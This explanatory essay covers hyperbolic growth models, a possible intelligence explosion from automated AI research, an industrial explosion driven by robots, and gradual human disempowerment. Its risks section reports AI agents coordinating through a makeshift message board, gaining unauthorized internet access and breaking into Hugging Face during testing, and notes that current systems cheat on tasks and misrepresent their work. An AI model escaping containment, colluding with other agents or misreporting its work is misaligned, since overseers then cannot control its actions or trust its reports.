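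The precision is misleading. Only two of the three speed-ups are transitions between economies, and the other compares brain size with economic output. The 6.3-year figure comes from Hanson's model. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and the model treats that as the middle of a slow transition to a faster industrial rate. He also tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, but gave a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular version of the argument in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson started from the 15-year figure and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and predicted doubling times of a week to a month, but those numbers give three weeks to three months.

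Hanson's method is even less informative about when the change would come. Foraging output doubled about nine times before farming took over, and farming output doubled between seven and eight times before industry did. If industry lasted for as many doublings as either of these, a new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for 16, the number of times brain size doubled, the new mode would arrive in 2072. When Hanson fitted his preferred model only to data from before 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the model predicted timing less reliably than growth rates.

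By Hanson's estimates, economic growth has twice sped up more than a hundredfold, and nobody could have predicted either change by extending the trend of the time. He suggested that a new mode of growth may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, which would make each transition a tipping point.

Hanson's account also suggests that a new growth mode starts as a small sector growing quickly inside a slower economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Most fast-growing sectors never transform the economy, because they slow down when they reach the economy's limits. Hanson thought that machines able to replace human labour were the most likely exception, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

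### One equation for 12,000 years

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, tried to capture the whole record in a single accelerating process disturbed by random shocks. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Loosely written, his equation is

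growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where y is gross world product and s and δ are constants. The exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, size makes no difference. If B is positive, a larger economy tends to grow faster, and without the shocks the curve can reach infinity at a finite date. In *On the probability of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the size-dependent part of the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

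The shocks accumulate, so a plague or an early invention alters everything after it. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BC, and output in the median case became infinite in 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side. The chance of output never becoming infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. A colleague of Roodman's noted in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives an even chance of explosive growth, at 30 per cent a year or more, by 2043.

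All these probabilities allow for the randomness of history and for uncertainty about the constants, but not for the possibility that a different equation describes the world better. Roodman tested his equation by fitting it to the data up to a given date and predicting the next figure. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than roughly nine-tenths of the simulated values, while the four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. The industrial revolution was too abrupt for the equation, which favours Hanson's staircase, and recent growth has been too slow and steady for it.

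Roodman took the curve seriously anyway, because ordinary economic assumptions produce it. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. One more round takes each input to 42 and output to 1,764. Output therefore grows 4-fold in the first round, 9-fold in the second and 49-fold in the third.

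Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how rich the economy is. Roodman objects that such models produce steady growth only because economists build it in. He thinks the real puzzle is why income per person in the United States has grown so steadily since 1820, at an average of 1.7 per cent a year.

Roodman did not treat 2047 as a forecast. Innovations take time to spread, and this delay is enough to prevent infinite output, although output could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could shoot up or crash. If another explosion does come, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

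The three studies support one another less than they seem to because they use similar data. Kremer and Hanson both relied on population figures that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones compiled for the period from 10,000 BC. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's joking admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for the early figures. His earliest figure for output is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

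### The slowdown since 1960

The most recent data are the most reliable, and they fit the theory worst. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on the history of world output, lists how long each doubling took. The first doubling after AD 1 took about 1,000 years, and the ones that followed took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of them ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and by Roodman's figures output doubled again between 2000 and 2019, so the doubling time has stopped shrinking. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

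People who expect acceleration to resume need to explain why it stopped in a way that doesn't also rule out a resumption. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the change to the fall in birth rates that comes with rising incomes. For most of the past 10,000 years, extra output led to more people, who had more ideas. Once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer had this effect. This would explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years. If new ideas also get harder to find, as the most plausible models in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* assume, even exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population.

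AI could restore the link if the economy could turn output into researchers by building computers instead of raising children. The machines would have to replace people in research and in most other work, because if they only helped, the slowly growing number of people would still limit the pace. Companies would also have to be able to keep using the extra output to build more machines, and the larger workforce would have to outweigh any increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas. The slowdown would then be what Roodman calls "a century-scale pause", a possibility he raises without endorsing. The historical record can't show whether these conditions would hold, because people did almost all the research in the period it covers.

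## The view that AI which improves AI could set off an intelligence explosion

AI research may become the first field that mainly produces more researchers. A company can copy a program that does scientists' work whenever it has a free computer to run it, so discoveries could again enlarge the research workforce, as in Kremer's model.

This is the modern form of Good's argument. Good didn't ask how hard the later improvements would be, but his successors put that difficulty into an equation. The argument now depends on two numbers that researchers can try to measure.

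### How the loop works

Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI systems, each as good at AI research as one of its human researchers.

1. The AI systems look for better ways to build and run AI. There are already small examples. Ord mentions an AI system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks.
2. A discovery raises algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same work takes half the computing power.
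3. The same chips can now run 20,000 researchers. If the discovery makes training cheaper instead, the company can train a more capable system and run better researchers.
4. The larger or better workforce makes the next discovery sooner, and the cycle starts again.

No step in this software loop requires new chips or staff. As Kurzweil noted, computers already help engineers design better chips. Chan and colleagues expect the software loop to be stronger than that one because, as AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work.

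Observers disagree about whether Good's loop has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, some see the current use of AI in research as an early stage of the loop. Others compare that use to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists usually model the loop with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

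dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ measures the gain from adding researchers. In Jones's model it is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the workforce raises the pace of discovery by 62 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same size, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

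With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows in percentage terms as technology advances. AI changes this because the amount of research labour then depends on efficiency. If AI does all the research and C is the computing power available to it,

L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

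growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, the growth rate rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce but also leaves harder problems, so growth accelerates if the extra researchers speed it up more than the harder problems slow it down. In the example, the doubled workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.62 and the harder problems multiply it by 0.71, so it rises by 15 per cent.

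This is the same threshold of one as in Cunningham and colleagues' model. The elasticity is 1 − β for the direct route and λ for the route through research labour, so their sum exceeds one when λ exceeds β.

The table compares three cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last when λ − β is 0.2, and 15 per cent more when it is −0.2.

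| λ − β | 2nd doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling | Total time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 13 days | 3.6 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 7 years | 50 years |

Twenty doublings make the algorithms about a million times more efficient. The top and bottom rows differ by less than two months at the second doubling, so early measurements might not be enough to tell which case applies.

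Writers use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used r for the ratio λ/β in their 2025 study for the research organization Forethought on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. When growth is steady, their r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour. If efficiency doubled seven times while research labour doubled five times, r would be 1.4.

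Both versions equal one when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4. The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. If λ and β were half as large, the ratio would still be 1.4, but each doubling would take only 7 per cent less time than the last. From here on, r means the ratio.

### More researchers or better ones

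The equation L = C × A counts researchers but does not measure their ability, so Ord says it describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, in which AI systems multiply without getting cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the fastest path presumably combines greater numbers with greater intelligence.

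Tadepalli is more reluctant to treat the number of researchers as a substitute for their ability. He points out that if it were, a large enough crowd of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early language models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and models capability and efficiency separately. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. More copies of an AI system speed up the tasks it can already do but don't help with the others.

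This objection can strengthen or weaken the case for an explosion. If a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace a brilliant one, doubling efficiency is worth less than the equation implies. But Chan and colleagues point out that an advance producing a brilliant AI researcher is worth more. The existing estimates of r can't settle which effect is larger, because they measure improvements in training efficiency, and nobody knows how to convert those into an equivalent number of researchers.

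### Software, chip design and chip production

The loop described so far involves only software. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two more loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps to produce more of them. The paper distinguishes three possible explosions, driven by software alone, by software and chip design, or by all three loops.

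The software loop is the fastest, because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion that includes the hardware loops might therefore start more gradually, though it could still become very fast. It would also spread power more widely, since making chips involves many countries and industries, whereas a software explosion could happen inside one company.

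Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress alone at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The software loop is the fastest and would leave society the least time to react, but by these estimates it is also the least likely to keep accelerating by itself. The figures are best read as informed judgements, because the article gives qualitative reasons for them and draws on mathematical work that was then unpublished.

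The loops can reinforce one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. A software loop too weak to accelerate growth by itself could therefore do so with help from better chips and more money.

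In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of work in other sectors leads to a finite-time singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough, but that is a demanding condition. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole process only ten times faster.

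The size of an explosion, which these conditions don't determine, depends on how far software can improve before it approaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the process many times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain quantities. To estimate the limit, they asked various people how efficiency could rise above the human brain's, and by how much. In a later comment, the author who did the interviews called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed with a critic that the range should have been much wider, which would have put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

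### The case made by 22 researchers

A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues gives the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper isn't an independent check on the Forethought models.

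Its first premise is that AI will soon do most, or possibly all, AI research. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. The authors cite a tentative extrapolation that by mid-2028 AI could complete months-long research projects. They concede that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

In May 2026, Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement. His forecast is about automation, which might not lead to an explosion if β turned out to be larger than λ.

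The paper next estimates how many researchers full automation would provide. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one test of AI research ability, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, and the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of people in research. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems and that OpenAI would divert all of this computing power from its customers.

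The authors suggest what such a workforce could do by considering the reverse case. If there were a tenth as many human researchers, or they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. But adding researchers might not speed up progress as much as losing them would slow it, because a laboratory that suddenly had ten times as many might not have enough computers for their experiments.

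#### How fast it could go

The paper's evidence on diminishing returns comes mainly from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. However, the 90 per cent ranges for two of the three subfields extend below one.

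Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the authors' figure for recent progress in training efficiency, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the first twelve months of this calculation, efficiency doubles almost four times, compared with nearly three times at today's pace. If the calculation continues indefinitely, efficiency becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold point. The authors acknowledge that the equations break down in this limit, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

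The 17-month estimate could be wrong even if r is right. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce would more than double the pace of discovery, which conflicts with the paper's point that additional researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ and β were both half as large, r would stay the same but the tenfold acceleration would take 32 months.

The starting pace is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every nine months, half the speed Chan and colleagues assume, though the two figures measure progress differently. Using the slower pace as well as the smaller exponents stretches the 32 months to more than five years. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any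 immediate jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

Chan and colleagues list several other reasons why the true r could be higher or lower:

- The historical estimates come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. Some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind current language models), yield large gains only with a lot of computing power. If the estimates credit software with gains that really depended on hardware, r is too high.
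- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better ways for it to use tools. This makes r too low.
- Ho and Whitfill counted the authors of published papers as a stand-in for research labour. Drawing the boundary of a field in the wrong place could bias the result in either direction.

They accept that r must eventually fall below one, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

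#### Other things that could slow the loop

The paper finds the evidence on computing power mixed. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Suppose useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training runs. A better algorithm lets an experiment of a given size use less computing power, but it also makes the largest runs effectively bigger, so the experiments have to grow too. The company can't run any more useful experiments than before, and the limited data available suggest that a software explosion would then be impossible. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might help them improve these predictions.

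Data may also run short. On current trends, the supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. AI systems can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. This is partly true of AI research, where they can make a change and test whether performance improves. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower and more expensive.

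Two other obstacles are harder to judge because the paper found no empirical data on which research tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress. The most important slow process is training, which can take three months or more for a leading model. Companies could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or use more efficient methods to shorten the training, but it isn't clear how much either would help.

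The paper concludes that a software-driven explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence so far, but it doesn't give a probability. Its case for acting now depends on the size of the potential harm as well as its likelihood.

### The risks they describe

The first risk is that capabilities would grow faster than society could adapt. In computer security, attackers and defenders might both speed up, but in biology the defenders could fall behind. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would still have to make the vaccine and give it to each person.

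The second is loss of control. If people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with harmful aims could sabotage the training of its successors or escape from the computers meant to contain it. The paper cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but little evidence about whether AI systems would sabotage their successors, because the agents weren't building any.

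The third is that an explosion could destroy checks on power. A country with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this could attack first. Within a country, leaders who had automated the work of government would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

The authors recognize that the harm could be smaller. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed humans in general, which would give society more time. It might also speed up safety research, and rivals might copy new capabilities quickly enough to preserve a balance of power.

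### What they ask governments to do

They first ask governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, because the most important systems are used for research there before the public sees them. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how quickly algorithms are improving. They would also report how they divide spending between human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help economists estimate r. Governments could require outside inspectors to evaluate systems before companies use them internally, or place inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

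Second, the authors want governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Options include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, procedures for pausing particular research in data centres, and ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement. The authors warn that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

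The third request is to prepare for the effects, because an explosion could happen faster than governments normally pass laws. Governments would write emergency plans, learn to use AI safely in their own work, strengthen legal limits on that use, and fund medical defences against biological attacks. Most of these measures would be useful even if r were below one. A limit on the speed of AI progress is harder to justify without better evidence that an explosion is likely, so there is good reason to begin with the reporting.

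## The view that software could come to direct the physical economy

The economic tipping point concerns software's control of physical resources, and an economy could reach it without an intelligence explosion. The idea has several sources and no clear author. In 2011 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a "second economy" of connected computers, running unseen beneath the familiar one. In *Where is technology taking the economy?* (2017), he gave the example of Oslo Airport, where he had checked in for a flight and sent off his luggage without dealing with an employee. He was describing computers that run parts of human businesses, not software that acquires factories. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and defines the technological singularity as a state in which the world economy no longer needs human input.

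An economy could meet that definition while people still owned all of it and decided what it produced, so it helps to separate three thresholds.

### Decisions, money and reproduction

1. Decisions: software decides how the economy uses its resources, for example by choosing suppliers and investments.
2. Money: software earns or raises the money to pay for those resources.
3. Reproduction: automated capital (chips, power plants, robots, factories) produces more of itself without human labour.

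Software can make decisions without owning any money. A trading program may move billions of dollars in a day, but the money belongs to a fund whose managers can switch the program off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that algorithms already make a small share of economic choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation. The decision threshold would be reached when algorithms made most economic choices.

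Software could also have money without being able to reproduce its own equipment. Suppose a program ran an online business well enough to cover its computing bills, and nobody else controlled its accounts. It could hire staff, rent offices and grow into a large company. But its chips would still come from factories staffed by people, and it would have to compete with other employers for workers.

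The order could also be reversed. People might own a fully automated chain of mines, power plants and robot factories and still make the important decisions. Such an economy could grow very fast even if software owned nothing. Predictions of explosive growth therefore depend mainly on whether machines can build more machines, while fears about losing control depend more on who makes the decisions and controls the money.

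### Growth from machines that make machines

Today's machines need people to work with them. If a haulage company buys twice as many lorries but hires no drivers, half the lorries stand idle. Capital receives about a third of income in rich economies, so in a standard model doubling all the machines raises output by only about 26 per cent. Each further investment adds less, until new machines only replace those that wear out. After that, income per person grows only as fast as technology improves.

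The limit disappears if factories can also make workers. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) makes this point about "ems", software copies of human brains that could run machines. Factories could make new ems as fast as new machines, so labour would grow as fast as capital.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled the extreme case in which machines do every task. Output is then

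Y = A × K

where K is the amount of capital and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. Doubling the machines now doubles output, however many there already are. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays fixed, the economy's growth rate is

growth = (saving share ÷ capital–output ratio) − depreciation

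The saving share is the part of output that goes into new capital. The capital–output ratio, which is 1/A, is the value of the capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. The numbers in the table are invented, but the top row roughly matches a rich economy today.

| Saving share | Capital–output ratio | Capital added each year | Depreciation | Growth |
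|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 8.3% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 16.7% | 5% | 11.7% |
| 60% | 3 | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 40% | 5% | 35% |

The economy in the top row has passed a tipping point, because its machines multiply without human labour. Each machine lasts 20 years on average and builds a twelfth of a new machine a year, or 1.67 machines over its lifetime. As with an epidemic, any number above one is enough for growth. Yet the economy grows by only 3.3 per cent a year, about as fast as the world economy has grown in recent decades.

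Replacing labour is therefore not enough for explosive growth, which also needs more productive capital and probably much more investment. With a ratio of 3, even an economy that saved everything would grow at 28 per cent, just short of the usual 30 per cent threshold. If it saved only a quarter of its output, the ratio would have to fall to about 0.7 to reach that threshold.

Trammell and Korinek note that wage earners currently save less than people who live mainly on income from capital, so automation could well raise saving by moving income from the first group to the second. But they also cite models in which retired people own most of the capital and want to spend it soon.

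Better technology would make capital more productive. Aghion and colleagues show that if A keeps rising, the growth rate rises without limit, although output stays finite at every date. Growth could accelerate slowly. If A improved by 2 per cent a year in the top-row economy, growth would start at 5.3 per cent and take about 70 years to reach 30 per cent. If machines also do all the research, output in their model reaches infinity at a finite date.

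#### What an AI worker would have to cost

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how fast an economy could grow by adding AI workers, assuming no technological progress. Computing hardware that matches one estimate of the human brain's capacity costs about $15,000. If software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain uses its own capacity, each purchase would add a worker. In their model, the economy would then grow by 30 per cent a year if it saved at least 20 per cent of its output, a normal rate for a Western country.

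This looks much easier than the table suggests because the model implies a far lower capital–output ratio. For 20 per cent saving to produce 30 per cent growth, all the capital in the economy, including AI workers, can be worth no more than about 67 cents per dollar of annual output. The model reaches this ratio by adding so many cheap workers that every building and machine produces much more than it does now. That is believable for an office that is empty at night, but less so for a blast furnace that already runs around the clock.

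The $15,000 also excludes the cost of a robot body. If every AI worker needed one costing another $30,000, the required saving share would rise to about 43 per cent. At $150,000 per worker, the economy would have to save everything it produced.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other main argument adds research, which produces the same kind of feedback as in Roodman's example. According to an estimate from US data, doubling research resources along with machines and AI workers eventually multiplies output by about 2.5 instead of 2, so growth becomes hyperbolic.

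Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, consider an economy that automates research but still needs people for production. With a similar estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and a constant population, growth would be slower than exponential. In their analysis, automating ordinary work would do more for growth than automating science.

Limited natural resources would slow the process, but growth could still be fast. Less than 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources today. If their supply were fixed and their share stayed at 5 per cent, growth in Trammell and Korinek's model would no longer accelerate for ever. But in the long run output would grow 20 times as fast as technology improves, compared with 1.5 times when labour is the limit.

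Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against putting much confidence in that figure because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

### The industrial explosion

Trammell and Korinek point out that rapid growth can come from machines that make machines, even if some services, such as restaurants and nurseries, still depend on human staff. The supply of robots and power plants would then grow much faster than the supply of services.

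Researchers at Forethought call this kind of growth an industrial explosion. *The industrial explosion* divides it into three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots take over the physical work. With existing physical technology, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year.
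3. Nanotechnology allows very small machines to build things close to the limits set by physics.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Hanson got a similar doubling time by extending his sequence of past growth modes.

The tenfold increase under AI direction may be the hardest to believe. If it took five years, output would have to grow by 58 per cent a year while people still did the physical work. AI could plan that work better and help unskilled workers do skilled jobs, but it couldn't make concrete set ten times as fast.

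*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates in more detail how fast robot factories could expand. It uses input–output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers the ore, electricity and machining that smelters need. Binder took the 2017 tables, which track 402 industries, and replaced human labour with robots and computers. He then used a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand.

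The answer was that physical output could double roughly every year if the economy reinvested everything. In the formula above, this means a capital–output ratio of roughly 1 instead of 3. The ratio is presumably lower partly because Binder's economy would make machinery, materials and energy, and would have few of the houses and shops that account for much of today's capital. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months, or grow by about 52 per cent a year. Even allowing for the time it takes to build factories, the doubling time would be well under two years.

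On this view, saving is low today because there would be no one to staff additional factories. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder expects countries and companies with automated industry to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another.

He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, but he doesn't assume any new science. He concedes that current systems are not close to AGI. He argues that AGI could operate robots, since remote work such as engineering and animation already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. A $30,000 robot that did the work of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

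#### The first few years

Growth would start much more slowly than the headline figure, because there are few robots today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years, or 19 per cent a year, and doubles again in the next two. Investors would compete for machinery and builders, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might even hire more people during the boom.

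He nevertheless expects robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years. But Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that robot production now doubles about every three years, averaged across types. Supplies of high-precision reducers, a kind of gear, limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times what manufacturers make now. To reach 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would have to double production about nine times, which would take 28 years at the average pace or nine years at one doubling a year.

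The comparison isn't entirely fair, because demand would be far higher if robots could do almost any job, and many of Binder's robots would be simple arms or self-driving excavators. But manufacturers would still have to build new factories, and Epoch AI doesn't expect output to rise much above the current trend until those factories open.

Some work might be hard to automate and become a bottleneck. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do it. If humans still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The argument assumes that displaced workers could learn the remaining tasks and move to where the work was. It also covers only physical production, and Binder accepts that human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods.

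His figures count steel, electricity and machines instead of money. When machines make everything, including more machines, the prices of those goods fall, so a yearly doubling of physical output might raise the value of world output much more slowly. Economists define explosive growth in terms of that value. An industrial explosion might therefore fail to meet their definition and still matter a great deal, especially to a country whose neighbour was doubling its weapons production every year.

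### A society of software

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. It would still depend on matter, energy and factories, because its computers would have to be built. The programs would design better computers and better machines for making them. People would be too slow to contribute and would soon be watching a "massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter".

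Hutter distinguished inward from outward growth. A society that grows inward turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, until they are as efficient as physics allows. People outside would gradually lose the ability to understand it, but it wouldn't need their land or materials. Hutter compared their experience to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

A society that expands outwards keeps turning more matter into computers, so it would compete with people for resources. Hutter thought that people could only flee, and that eventually the society would spread too fast for them to escape. Such a society clearly passes the economic tipping point. An inward-looking society might not, since its internal economy could become enormous without using more land or materials.

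Hutter gave an evolutionary reason to expect outward growth. Programs that seek more computing power will displace those that don't, so the survivors will keep seeking more however much they already have. The argument assumes free competition among many programs. Hutter allowed that a single mind, or a tightly governed society, could be more peaceful.

He also thought an intelligence explosion was implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. Those who expect one from software alone disagree. If he is right, a society of programs would need more or better hardware to become much more intelligent, and would have to deal with the physical economy to get it.

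### Losing control without a takeover

In Hutter's outward expansion scenario, people lose a contest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control through "gradual disempowerment", with no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no AI system trying to seize power.

This view starts from the premise that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies pay people to work, people spend their wages, and companies make what sells. If AI systems did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would also lose their force.

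Governments need people too, as taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens without losing revenue, as some oil-rich states do now. Binder, who is far more optimistic about production, shares this worry and writes, "Full automation could make every state a petrostate."

This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Students may stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. The companies that profit can use their wealth to lobby against laws that would protect human workers. Each step is a sensible response to competition, so making every AI system obedient would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

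People could lose control of most of the economy and still live comfortably, at least for a time. If the economy grew tenfold while the share people controlled fell from all of it to a fifth, they would have twice as many resources as before but very little say in the economy's direction. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

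Predictions about wages don't show which form is more likely. In Trammell and Korinek's models, labour's share of income usually falls towards zero after full automation, but wages can still be good because the economy is vastly larger. Wages do worse when land is scarce, which somewhat supports the darker scenario.

Trammell and Korinek also mention work in which people might stay in demand, including childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. They note that spending on horses has never approached zero, although motor vehicles replaced them long ago. This is mildly reassuring about people's income but not about their control, because overseeing AI is the only job on the list that would give them much influence over the economy.

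*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, notes that both assume technological progress would continue without interruption while people lost power. That assumption is open to doubt, because the early stages would give people both a reason and the means to interrupt progress. Many workers would lose their jobs while they could still vote and while companies still needed some workers. Governments could slow automation, or allow it and spread the ownership of machines more widely.

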